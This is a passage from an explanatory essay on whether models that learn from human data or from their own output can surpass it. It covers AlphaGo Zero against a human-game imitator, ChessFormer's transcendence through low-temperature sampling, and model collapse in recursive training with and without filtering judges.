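The imitator learned from amateur games, although Silver and colleagues call its targets "expert moves" in the text and label the games as amateur in the table. Its prediction accuracy dropped from 60.4% on amateur games to 54.3% on professional ones. Judging by Maia, a network trained on professional games would have predicted them better, and it might well have played better too. AlphaGo Zero beat the imitator of amateurs within 24 hours, but it might have taken longer to beat an imitator of professionals.

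The supply of human games was also finite. The original AlphaGo's training set contained about 30 million KGS positions. If the imitator had a similar number and trained on as many batches as AlphaGo Zero, it saw each position nearly fifty times. AlphaGo Zero saw each of its own positions about twice on average, assuming 150 moves per game.

This repetition did little harm to move prediction. The imitator's accuracy was 62.0% on its training games and 60.4% on new ones, so it had not simply memorised the training games. More amateur games would probably have helped it only slightly. The shortage of games was more serious for value prediction, which had the low weight because the network might otherwise have memorised results.

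The training targets also differed. A human game records only the move played in each position, while AlphaGo Zero's search also shows how the alternatives compared. In the Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues, that extra information added about 50 Elo points, a useful gain but too small to explain a gap that kept growing.

AlphaGo Zero used more computation than the imitator in the same training time because it also had to generate its training games during its three days, whereas people had already played the imitator's. At a steady rate, it would have played about 1.6 million games in the first 24 hours. Silver and colleagues write that reinforcement learning needs "just a few more hours to train" than learning from human games, but that comparison measures elapsed time and leaves out the extra computation.

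Others have repeated the self-play side of the comparison. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open-source version of AlphaZero that trained for nine days on 2,000 graphics processors and played 20 million games. The network had as many blocks (groups of layers) as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and its developers call it superhuman and "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's. Groups outside DeepMind can therefore reach this level through self-play, though few could have afforded it at the time.

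### What the ratings can separate

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between the AlphaGo versions, with five seconds per move. One player used AlphaGo Zero's network without search and chose the most probable move.

| Program | Elo rating | Training on human games | Use of self-play | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | None | Targets for moves and values | Yes |
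| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | At the start | Targets for moves and values | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | For its move choices | Repeated training of the value network | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | For its move choices | A stronger policy, then a value network | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | None | Targets for moves and values | No |

AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, ran on 176 graphics processors, while Master and Zero each used four of Google's AI chips. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings, because ratings based only on games between related programs come out too high.

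After 40 days of training its network to copy the search, AlphaGo Zero was still rated 2,130 Elo points lower without the search than with it. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody has played enough games to check.

On the other hand, the network alone was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, so it would win about 37 games in 100 against it. AlphaGo Fan had used a large search to beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero's network came close to that level while looking at each position only once, so the network had learned much of what its search found during training.

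The gap of 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master is harder to interpret because Master differed from Lee in two ways. It learned from its own searches, as Zero did, and it had the newer network design. In the experiment with a fixed set of games, switching to residual layers, which make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 points, and combining the two networks added around 600 more. One can't simply subtract these figures from the gap, since the programs and hardware were different, but the design alone might account for most of it. The imitator is the better test of the training method because it had the same design as AlphaGo Zero.

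Master shows that starting from human games need not permanently limit a program to human strength. Like the imitator, it started from human games, but self-play and search then took it past the best professionals. Once Master was training on its own search results, human moves were no longer its targets, so nothing in the loss held it to their level.

Master finished 327 points below AlphaGo Zero. That gap predicts about 87 wins in 100 for Zero, close to the 89 it won in their match. The human games may have left Master with lasting weaknesses, but Master also used handcrafted input features and rollouts, which are quick simulated games that help to evaluate a position, and it may have trained for a different length of time. Rollouts had helped the original AlphaGo. In 2016, the version that combined them with the value network won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only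 one or the other. It's unclear whether they still helped Master, which had a much better network. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether training first on human games does lasting harm.

### The two policies of 2016

The original AlphaGo offers another comparison between networks with the same structure. DeepMind trained a policy network to imitate KGS players, then improved a copy of it through self-play.

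Without any search, the reinforcement-trained network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained on human games, equivalent to a lead of over 240 Elo points. The judge was used only in training, so search during these games can't explain the difference.

However, some of the 80% may have come from more consistent play rather than better moves. Silver and colleagues had the trained network sample its moves from its policy, and presumably the imitator did the same. An imitator that samples at temperature 1 sometimes plays the unlikely blunders it has learned from people, and reinforcement learning makes such moves rarer. A match in which both networks always played their most probable move would have shown how much this consistency contributed.

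Inside the search, however, AlphaGo played better with the imitator, presumably because its candidate moves were more varied. The search formula shows why variety could matter. Suppose the network's preferred move has a steady value of 0.2 and the only alternative is untried. In AlphaGo Zero's version of the formula, with the constant c set to 1, the search first tries the alternative after fewer than 50 simulations if its prior is 0.05, but only after about 42,000 if its prior is 0.001. If the alternative is the winning move, a search with the narrower policy will probably never try it.

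By contrast, AlphaGo played better with a value network that had learned from the reinforcement-trained policy's games than with one that had learned from the imitator's games.

AlphaGo Zero succeeded without human candidate moves. Its visit-share targets and the noise in its training games probably preserved enough variety in the moves for the search. However, DeepMind did not test the search with the imitator's move probabilities and AlphaGo Zero's own value estimates.

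## ChessFormer: an imitator stronger than the players it copied

The Go imitator almost certainly searched when it played, so we can't tell from it whether imitation alone produces a player better than its demonstrators. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in chess. It trained three networks, each named ChessFormer, on games between weak players, with no reward in training and no search in play. Two of the three played far better than anyone in their training data, but only when they chose their moves at a very low temperature.

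### Why an exact copier can't do it

Zhang and colleagues call this result transcendence, and they define it for a group of k experts. An expert here is anyone who contributes data, however weak. In position x, expert i plays move y with probability f_i(y|x). A reward r(x,y) scores each move, and R(f) is the average reward that a policy f earns over a set of test positions. The imitator f̂ transcends its sources if

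R(f̂) > max R(f_i), taken over all the experts.

It must therefore beat the best contributor. The reward serves only to compare the players, and the imitator never sees it.

The proof that an exact copier fails this test is a general form of the argument about the taxi program. Suppose that in every position each expert is equally likely to have supplied the recorded move. The data then contain move y with probability (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x), the average of the experts' probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, f̂ equals that average. The reward of an averaged policy is the average of the rewards:

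R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i)

An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one expert does at least as well as the imitator. If three experts earn 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the imitator earns 0.6.

### What a low temperature changes

Suppose the best move in a position scores 1 and every other move scores 0. Players find the best move 60% of the time, and their errors are spread over many other moves. An imitator that samples at temperature 1 then scores 0.6 on average, while one that always plays its most probable move scores 1.

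Now suppose 60% of players make the same mistake and the other 40% find the best move. A model that samples moves in those proportions scores 0.4 on average. If the temperature is lowered until the model always plays the most probable move, it makes the common mistake every time and scores 0.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the imitator that always plays its most probable move beats the best expert. They describe this as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning move doesn't need a majority. For example, ten players might each know a different kind of position perfectly and choose at random among 30 legal moves in the other nine kinds. An imitator trained equally on all ten gives the best move a probability of 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/30 = 0.13, and every other move 0.03. Its most probable move is always right, even though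 nine of the ten players are guessing in any given position. If the ten kinds of position are equally common, each player alone picks the best move 13% of the time.

The vote can also select a move that is no player's first choice. One player might choose bad move A 55% of the time and good move B 45% of the time, while another chooses bad move C 55% of the time and B 45%. Each player's favourite move is bad, but averaging the two gives B 45% and A and C 27.5% each, so the imitator plays B. A single expert is enough if the errors are random slips, because the imitator then learns what the player does when not slipping.

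This can also happen without neural networks. The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, and a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgements can predict better than the expert.

### The experiment

The games came from Lichess, a free chess server that recorded about a billion of them between January and October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict a game's written record one character at a time. It received no board or list of rules, so it had to infer from the text where the pieces stood. The record includes the game's result only after the last move.

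Each network's rating came from 100 games against Stockfish at each of three strength settings. Earlier games against the Maia programs had put those settings at Lichess ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Elsewhere, the paper rates the first network at about 1450, which is still 450 points above the best player it copied and enough to score about 93% against that player. At temperature 1, neither network exceeded the top rating in its training data, which agrees with the proof.

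The comparison with human players is indirect because it relies on Stockfish and Maia. Human ratings also depend on the clock. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a later chess imitator, finds that 24.5% of blitz (fast) games on Lichess end because a player runs out of time, which is hardly a problem for a program that moves instantly. Some of the 450-point gap may therefore reflect time trouble rather than worse moves, though time trouble would need to have a large effect to explain all of it.

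To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the weakest network, at temperature 0.001, played against Stockfish. For each move the network made, they sampled 100 alternatives from it at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
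| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain averaged 2.15 percentage points per move, with little change in most positions and more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that the vote removes some of the blunders. The network made about 38 moves per game, so small average gains add up.

The last column also shows that the real network is far from the worked example. Even at the lowest temperature, it missed Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time. Many of the moves it played instead were presumably good enough, but the players' errors evidently aren't all spread across different moves.

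### Why the third network didn't improve

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one.

They checked this by measuring the entropy of players' moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games. Entropy measures how varied the moves are, and is highest when players spread their choices evenly over the legal moves. As predicted, average entropy fell as the rating cap rose.

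This is thin evidence for the explanation. The comparison used only three datasets, and most positions after move 16 occur just once, so the measurement leaves out the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. Entropy also measures any kind of variety, so it doesn't distinguish players who choose among several good moves from players who make varied mistakes.

Another possible explanation for why both improved networks stopped near 1500 is that a network of this size can't play much better without the board position as input, no matter whose games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same three sets of games would help separate the two explanations.

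Lack of search doesn't by itself prevent strong play. Badanin cites a 270-million-parameter network that reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess without search, but it learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves, so a judge supplied its training targets.

Badanin's own CHSM8 is a purer imitator. It has 210 million parameters, learned from 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or higher, and always plays the legal move it scores highest. It reached 1837 against a weakened Stockfish, and further training on players rated 2200 or higher took it to 1890. Badanin warns that this scale is not a Lichess rating, so the figures can't show whether CHSM8 beats the people it copied. (Badanin also mentions Maia-3, a 2026 program with an architecture named Chessformer. It is a different system from the one Zhang and colleagues built.)

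In general, a vote among stronger players should help less. They make fewer careless slips, so a larger share of their errors comes from positions that are hard for everyone, where they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". The blog post *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* praises the paper's restraint in attributing the gain to a specific mechanism, and considers this explanation a start on studying AI as a channel for collective intelligence.

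The paper also includes a small test with text, in which language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters scored better on questions about Wikipedia passages at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove noise. The test doesn't show transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the people whose writing they learned from.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

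The proof against exact copying assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, but real authors choose their subjects. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and described two more ways an imitator can beat its sources, which they call skill selection and skill generalisation. They call the majority vote skill denoising.

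Skill selection works when people write mostly about what they know. For example, suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's. Each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, and the other wrote the rest. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both subjects, each author scores 0.5. An exact copier at temperature 1 scores 0.9, which is higher than either author's score but no higher than the accuracy of its corpus.

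For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact copier can beat both only if

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where g(a|x) is the probability that a text on subject x came from a. In words, the better expert on a subject must also tend to be the one who writes about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It also holds if one author knows everything, the other knows nothing and the knowledgeable one writes more, and no copier could then beat the better author.

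Skill generalisation covers questions that no single expert can answer. One person may know who founded a company, and another may know where that founder was born. A model that learned from both could name the birthplace of the company's founder.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three with a network of invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote millions of short paragraphs about these facts. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. After training on their paragraphs, GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

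In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in a few subjects. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects. It fell when they wrote more about things they didn't know. The experts' false beliefs seem to have been random here too, so voting probably explains some of the accuracy.

Generalisation was much harder. Abreu and colleagues gave a larger, billion-parameter model 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that needed facts from two experts, compared with the 20% it would have got by guessing from simple associations between words. The model could recall the separate facts almost perfectly, so it mostly failed at combining them. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the score to 37%.

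The model's accuracy rose to over 60% when it could write out the intermediate fact. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into one of selection, because each written step is a question that some expert could answer.

The paper mentions "skill discovery" only as something its framework doesn't capture. The term presumably means an ability that no contributor had and that doesn't follow from combining their knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences would be a plausible example, but ChessFormer offers none.

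### Can predicting text demand more than writing it?

The taxonomy starts from what the experts know. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, starts from the training task instead. He argues that the task of predicting human text does not make human ability the upper limit, because a text can be much harder to predict than to write.

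His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To write a line, a person picks 53 and 59 and multiplies them to get 3,127. A model that has read only "3,127" must factor the number to predict what comes next. With large primes, the writer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

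The results section of a scientific paper has the same asymmetry. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model has to predict the numbers. The same is true of news reports, and of a passage that its author revised for hours but the model must predict one token at a time.

Yudkowsky also discusses human error. To predict which mistake a person will make, a model needs information about that person, and possibly the right answer as well. He compares the model to an actress who may play a character's errors perfectly without being prone to them herself.

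The argument refutes the view that training stops rewarding improvement at human level. A model that predicted experimental results better than any scientist would have a lower training penalty than one that didn't. The corpus also contains information that its writers could not have worked out themselves. A clerk who records each day's rainfall needs no skill at forecasting, but a model that learns to predict the next entry might become a better forecaster than the clerk, because the entries carry information from the weather itself.

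It is much weaker as a forecast of what models will learn. A network won't necessarily learn to factor just because factoring would reduce its penalty. In the list of primes, the model can learn that large primes never end in an even digit. It can also learn to divide, which gives it the second prime once it has read the first. Those easier skills reduce some of the penalty, and training may never get as far as factoring. Similarly, random human slips are close to unpredictable, so a model with limited capacity does better to learn how often they happen. For systematic errors, the easiest method may be to reproduce the faulty reasoning, which would make the model more like the person who makes the errors and less like the actress playing that person.

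Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. A reviewer under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that being a human has no upper limit of difficulty either, since a more intelligent person does better at it. A defender replied that the post's argument only requires the task to demand more than human ability, as practically all tasks do, including chess. On that reading, the claim is correct but hardly specific to language models. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people are predictors too, since they predict what they will sense next.

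*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether a chess network loses information about the position when it imitates a weak player or merely stops using it. The study examined Maia-2, a single network that predicts the moves of players at whatever rating the user sets. It used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

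The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which converts that activity into a choice of move. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only at the highest setting still achieved 80.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on practice with the weak settings.

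Maia-2 does resemble the actress, at least for facts about the current board. Jiao and colleagues didn't test longer plans. The network hadn't exceeded its data either, because it had also trained on players rated 2000 and above, and it already predicted the recovered moves for those players. The retraining used a chess engine's best moves, so bringing out the hidden ability took a judge. Each retrained layer specialised in one concept and mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts.

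This does not contradict the proof about exact copying. A perfect predictor that samples at temperature 1 plays as the recorded players did, including their mistakes, even if it has the ability to play better. That ability can appear only if something changes how the system chooses its output.

### Is a majority vote a judge?

Sampling at a low temperature acts as a vote that picks moves by popularity alone, so it is not a judge. Zhang and colleagues needed Stockfish to find out that the popular moves were better.

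Good moves are probably popular because human players had a judge, the rules of chess, which determine who wins. Players lose games after they blunder, and many learn from it, so the rules have already influenced which moves are common by the time the games reach the training data. The vote combines the lessons of thousands of players without requiring information about how they learned them.

The same vote combines much less knowledge when the contributors never find out whether they were right. A model trained on a century of horoscopes and run at a low temperature would write a very typical horoscope, but there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate.

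Repeating the vote also can't produce further gains the way repeating the search does for AlphaGo Zero. Once ChessFormer always plays its most probable move, its games would contain almost no disagreement about which move to play, so lowering the temperature of a second network trained on them would change almost nothing. Researchers have since used majority votes among a language model's own answers as a training reward. The vote then takes the place of a judge, but it can't detect an error that most of the answers share.

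## Models retrained on their own unselected output

ChessFormer was trained once, on human games. Suppose the taxi company stops recording its drivers and uses its program to produce the training data. The program generates ten thousand trips by sampling at temperature 1. A second program learns from those trips and generates ten thousand more to train a third, and so on. Nobody times the trips or throws any away.

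### Drift without direction

If the first program turns left at the bridge 60% of the time, ten thousand trips over the bridge will contain about 6,000 left turns. The actual number might be 5,950 or 6,060, and the second program will copy that. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the share stays at 60% in every later round. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the same for words in a body of text that machines keep regenerating:

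E[μ_{t+1} | μ_t] = μ_t

Here μ_t is the share of the text in round t made up of a given group of words. The result holds for both slow and fast routes, so nothing in the loop makes the program produce shorter trips.

A route can disappear, though, and an exact copier can't bring it back. The chance that a route of frequency p is absent from n independent trips is (1 − p)^n. In a sample of 10,000 trips, a short cut with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 0.9999^10,000 chance of being absent, or about 37%. The chance falls to about 5% for a route with a frequency of three in 10,000, and to about one in 22,000 for a route with a frequency of ten in 10,000.

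Population geneticists call this random loss "drift". In their standard model, the Wright–Fisher process, each generation is a random sample of the previous one, as in the taxi programs. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares drift to the way rare surnames die out in small villages.

If the rounds of retraining go on long enough, only one route is left. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the chance of a given output being the one that survives equals its frequency in the original data. So if 30% of the drivers' trips were good, there is a 30% chance that the last route is good. The expected quality is unchanged, but every passenger now gets the same trip.

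A model that copies the distribution of its training data exactly takes a very long time to lose its variety when retrained on its own output. In Gilestro's model, the chance that two random outputs differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round, so with 10,000 samples it takes about 6,900 rounds to halve. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that a word with λ occurrences in the original text has a probability of at least about 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least about a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

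Real networks don't copy exactly, so they can lose variety much faster than the theory predicts. Gilestro put several through the same loop. Two that generated sequences assigned some probability to sequences they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than predicted but also kept producing spurious sequences. A network that drew handwritten digits instead concentrated on its most common shapes. It began with thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen rounds it drew only one kind.

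Sampling at a low temperature also speeds up the loss of variety, because it adds a bias towards common outputs over rare ones in every round.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the training sets of later models. Early on, the models lose rare outputs. Later, they converge on outputs that hardly resemble the original data and usually vary much less.

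Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They first trained the model further on the real text. Then they cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. The continuations made up an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on this artificial dataset. They ran the whole sequence five times.

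The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on wikitext2 and 34 afterwards. Models that learned only from generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but this reading fits the starting figure of 34. Evidently these models still learned a good part of the task. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, the loss was minor.

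The sample outputs look worse than one would expect from those figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about church architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

Later generations produced more passages to which the original model assigned high probability, as one would expect if rare outputs were disappearing. But they also produced some that the original model would never have generated. Drift can't explain those, because a model that copied its training data exactly would add nothing new. They are copying errors that later models learned as if they were data.

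The experiment is an imperfect test of the drift argument for three other reasons. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the most probable result, so the output was closer to sampling at a low temperature than at a temperature of 1. The prompts were real text in every generation. And the model that did best on real validation text became the base for later generations, a small amount of selection that probably made the damage look milder.

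### Keeping the original data

Nobody has to delete the human text before adding machine-written text to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if the data accumulate instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on that alone or on everything so far. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "original" data in this experiment was already synthetic.)

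The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories accumulated alongside the old ones. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but wholly machine-written sets also got worse, though more slowly.

The theory behind this is simple for linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data. Let the first model's squared error be 1. With replacement, each round adds 1, so the error reaches 100 after 100 rounds. With accumulation, the new data make up 1/i of the dataset in round i and add 1/i² to the error, so the total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64. With the larger all-synthetic datasets, round i adds 1/i, so the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.

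In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it did not, and the pictures lost details such as glasses.

A little fresh real data in each round can also preserve most of the variety. In Gilestro's model, m real samples per round maintain a fraction 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, provided that they are a small minority of the training set. One sample keeps two thirds and ten keep 95%, regardless of the number of generated samples. Preserving rare outputs takes far more real data. An output that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in each round's batch if the batch contains 10,000 real samples. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) find in *Lost in Retraining* that in some simple statistical models, even a single outside data point per round prevents complete collapse.

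That seems hard to reconcile with the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), which states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Some researchers use it for a total loss of variety, others for an error that grows without limit, and others for any lasting disadvantage compared with real data. A model retrained on its own output can avoid the first two and still have the third.

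None of these remedies makes the model better than its source. In the regression example, the first model has an error of 1, and accumulation keeps the error between 1 and 1.64. The language models that improved slightly probably did so because later models trained for more steps on their larger datasets. The test also measured how well the models predicted the original stories, so a model that had learned to write better stories might well have scored worse.

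Without a judge, repeated retraining can still change a model's output in a consistent direction if the learner finds some data easier to learn. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive networks can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. This preference for easily learned data could make a language tidier, but it gives no reason to expect sentences in that language to be true more often.

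### The odds with a judge

Suppose a dispatcher checks each made-up trip before the next program trains on it. She accepts good trips at a rate a and bad ones at a rate b. If a share q of the trips is good, the ratio of good to bad trips among those she accepts is aq to b(1 − q). Her check therefore multiplies the odds of a good trip, q/(1 − q), by a/b. A program that exactly reproduces the mix of accepted trips keeps the new odds, and the next check multiplies them by a/b again.

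| Dispatcher | Good trips at start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | 30% | 56% | 79% | 92% |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | 30% | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| a = b | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.9 | 30% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shares depend only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A dispatcher who accepts 9% of good trips and 3% of bad ones gets the same shares as the dispatcher in the first row, but the program has to generate ten times as many trips. According to *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), population geneticists add selection to the Wright–Fisher process in much the same way, by biasing the choice of parent.

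Selection also protects good outputs from drift. Suppose the only good route appears once in ten thousand trips. Without a judge, the route has a one in ten thousand chance of eventually replacing all the others. If the dispatcher in the first row reviews enough trips to fill a training set with ten thousand accepted ones, each rare good trip leaves about three copies on average instead of one. The route then has about a 6% chance of dying out, and otherwise it spreads.

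The table is calculated as if the dispatcher's mistakes were independent from round to round. Suppose instead that a third of the bad trips look perfect to her, so she accepts those 90% of the time and rejects all the others. Her overall b is still 0.3 in the first round, and the share of good trips rises from 30% to 56%. After that, the only bad trips left are the ones that look perfect to her, so a equals b and the share stays at 56% in every later round.

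### How good must the judge be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a single round of filtering for a model that sorts examples into two classes. They call the acceptance rates φ and ψ instead of a and b, and derive a breakdown point

p* = 1/(1 + b/a)

With unlimited data, the new model becomes always right if the generator's error rate is below p*, and always wrong if it is above. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, p* is 0.75. A generator that is wrong 70% of the time is just below that threshold, and 56% of its accepted examples are correct.

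The new model reaches 100% in one round, rather than 56%, because it fits one simple rule to all the labels instead of copying them in proportion. This works like a majority vote and removes scattered errors, as low temperature did for ChessFormer. Without a filter, p* is 0.5, so the vote succeeds if most labels are right. In real tasks, generated errors are rarely this scattered.

In a more realistic experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices from 200,000 solved examples. It got 20.2% of new cases right to within 1%. When they kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the network gave the highest probability was right in only 19.2%. The network could often produce a good answer, but its own probabilities did not help to identify it.

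Feng and colleagues went on to train fresh networks on up to 10 million generated answers. Without a filter, the new network was worse than the generator even at that size. With an exact checker, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried checkers that accepted every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. The new network overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, when the checker still accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. They call this threshold close to the generator's error rate, as the theory requires, though the rate in their own accuracy table is nearer 80%.

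They also fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a large collection of news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and different judges chose which summaries to keep. One judge scored each summary by the number of words it shared with the professional one. Training on the highest-scoring eighth gave better results than training on all the professional summaries. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), researchers have since found other settings where a filtered subset beats the full human-written dataset.

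This result is weaker evidence of improvement over human data than it sounds. The judge's scoring relied on the professional summaries, so human writing entered the training through the judge. The final test also used the same word count, which favours a model trained on the highest-scoring examples.

A stronger model was not automatically a better judge. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices from Llama-2's summaries did no better than a random selection. Llama-2's own choices helped, probably because it chose among many more articles than it had first trained on, and so got new information from the articles. The result depends on the gap between a and b on this generator's output, and a judge's own writing ability is a poor guide to that gap.

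### Many rounds with the same judge

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the long-run effect of repeated filtering. In their regression setting, the judge accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what the judge expects. Each round moves the model closer to the centre of the judge's beliefs, and with enough samples the model reaches it. If that centre is one unit from the truth, the model also ends up one unit from the truth, which is an improvement if it began three units away but a decline if it began half a unit away.

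In one experiment, a network first learned to draw digits from only 500 real images. A judge trained on 60,000 real images then picked the most realistic 10% of the network's drawings of each digit for the next round of training. The drawings improved quickly at first and then levelled off. On a standard measure of distance from real images, the best network scored 21.17 after 40 rounds, against 17.56 for a network trained directly on the 60,000 images. Selection by the judge gave the generator much of the benefit of those images, but it did not surpass direct training on them. Weaker judges led to an earlier plateau or to a decline.

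Yi and colleagues repeated the test for 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news, again using human-written summaries to judge its output. With the filter, the scores rose and then levelled off. Without it, they fluctuated around the starting point, so retraining on unselected output did not improve the model here but did no clear harm.

A judge can also cause the loss of variety that people hope it will prevent. If a hospital checks synthetic patient records against those of its own patients, records of a disease it has never treated will look like mistakes. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple statistical model that a judge with such a narrow reference drives variety towards zero, even if all earlier data stay in the training set, which was enough to prevent collapse without a judge. The paper also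 reports that combining reference information from several institutions, without sharing the records, reduced the loss.

A judge's preferences have a similar effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an image generator that produced more and more aeroplanes as it was retrained on pictures chosen by a judge that ranked aeroplanes highest. The judge may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people whose preferences shift with the output they see, and lists preference drift and a collapse of diversity as the risks.

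*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reduced collapse in image generators by selecting directly for variety, with a rule based on entropy, the measure of variety that Zhang and colleagues used for chess moves. This helps a generator keep what it already has. For text, Riis proves that filters that accept whatever is typical drive a body of text towards shallow patterns that a simple model can reproduce, while filters that reward quality, correctness or novelty can sustain deeper structure. He adds that if only finished proofs and working programs pass the filter, later models never see the failed attempts, which they may need to learn how to search.

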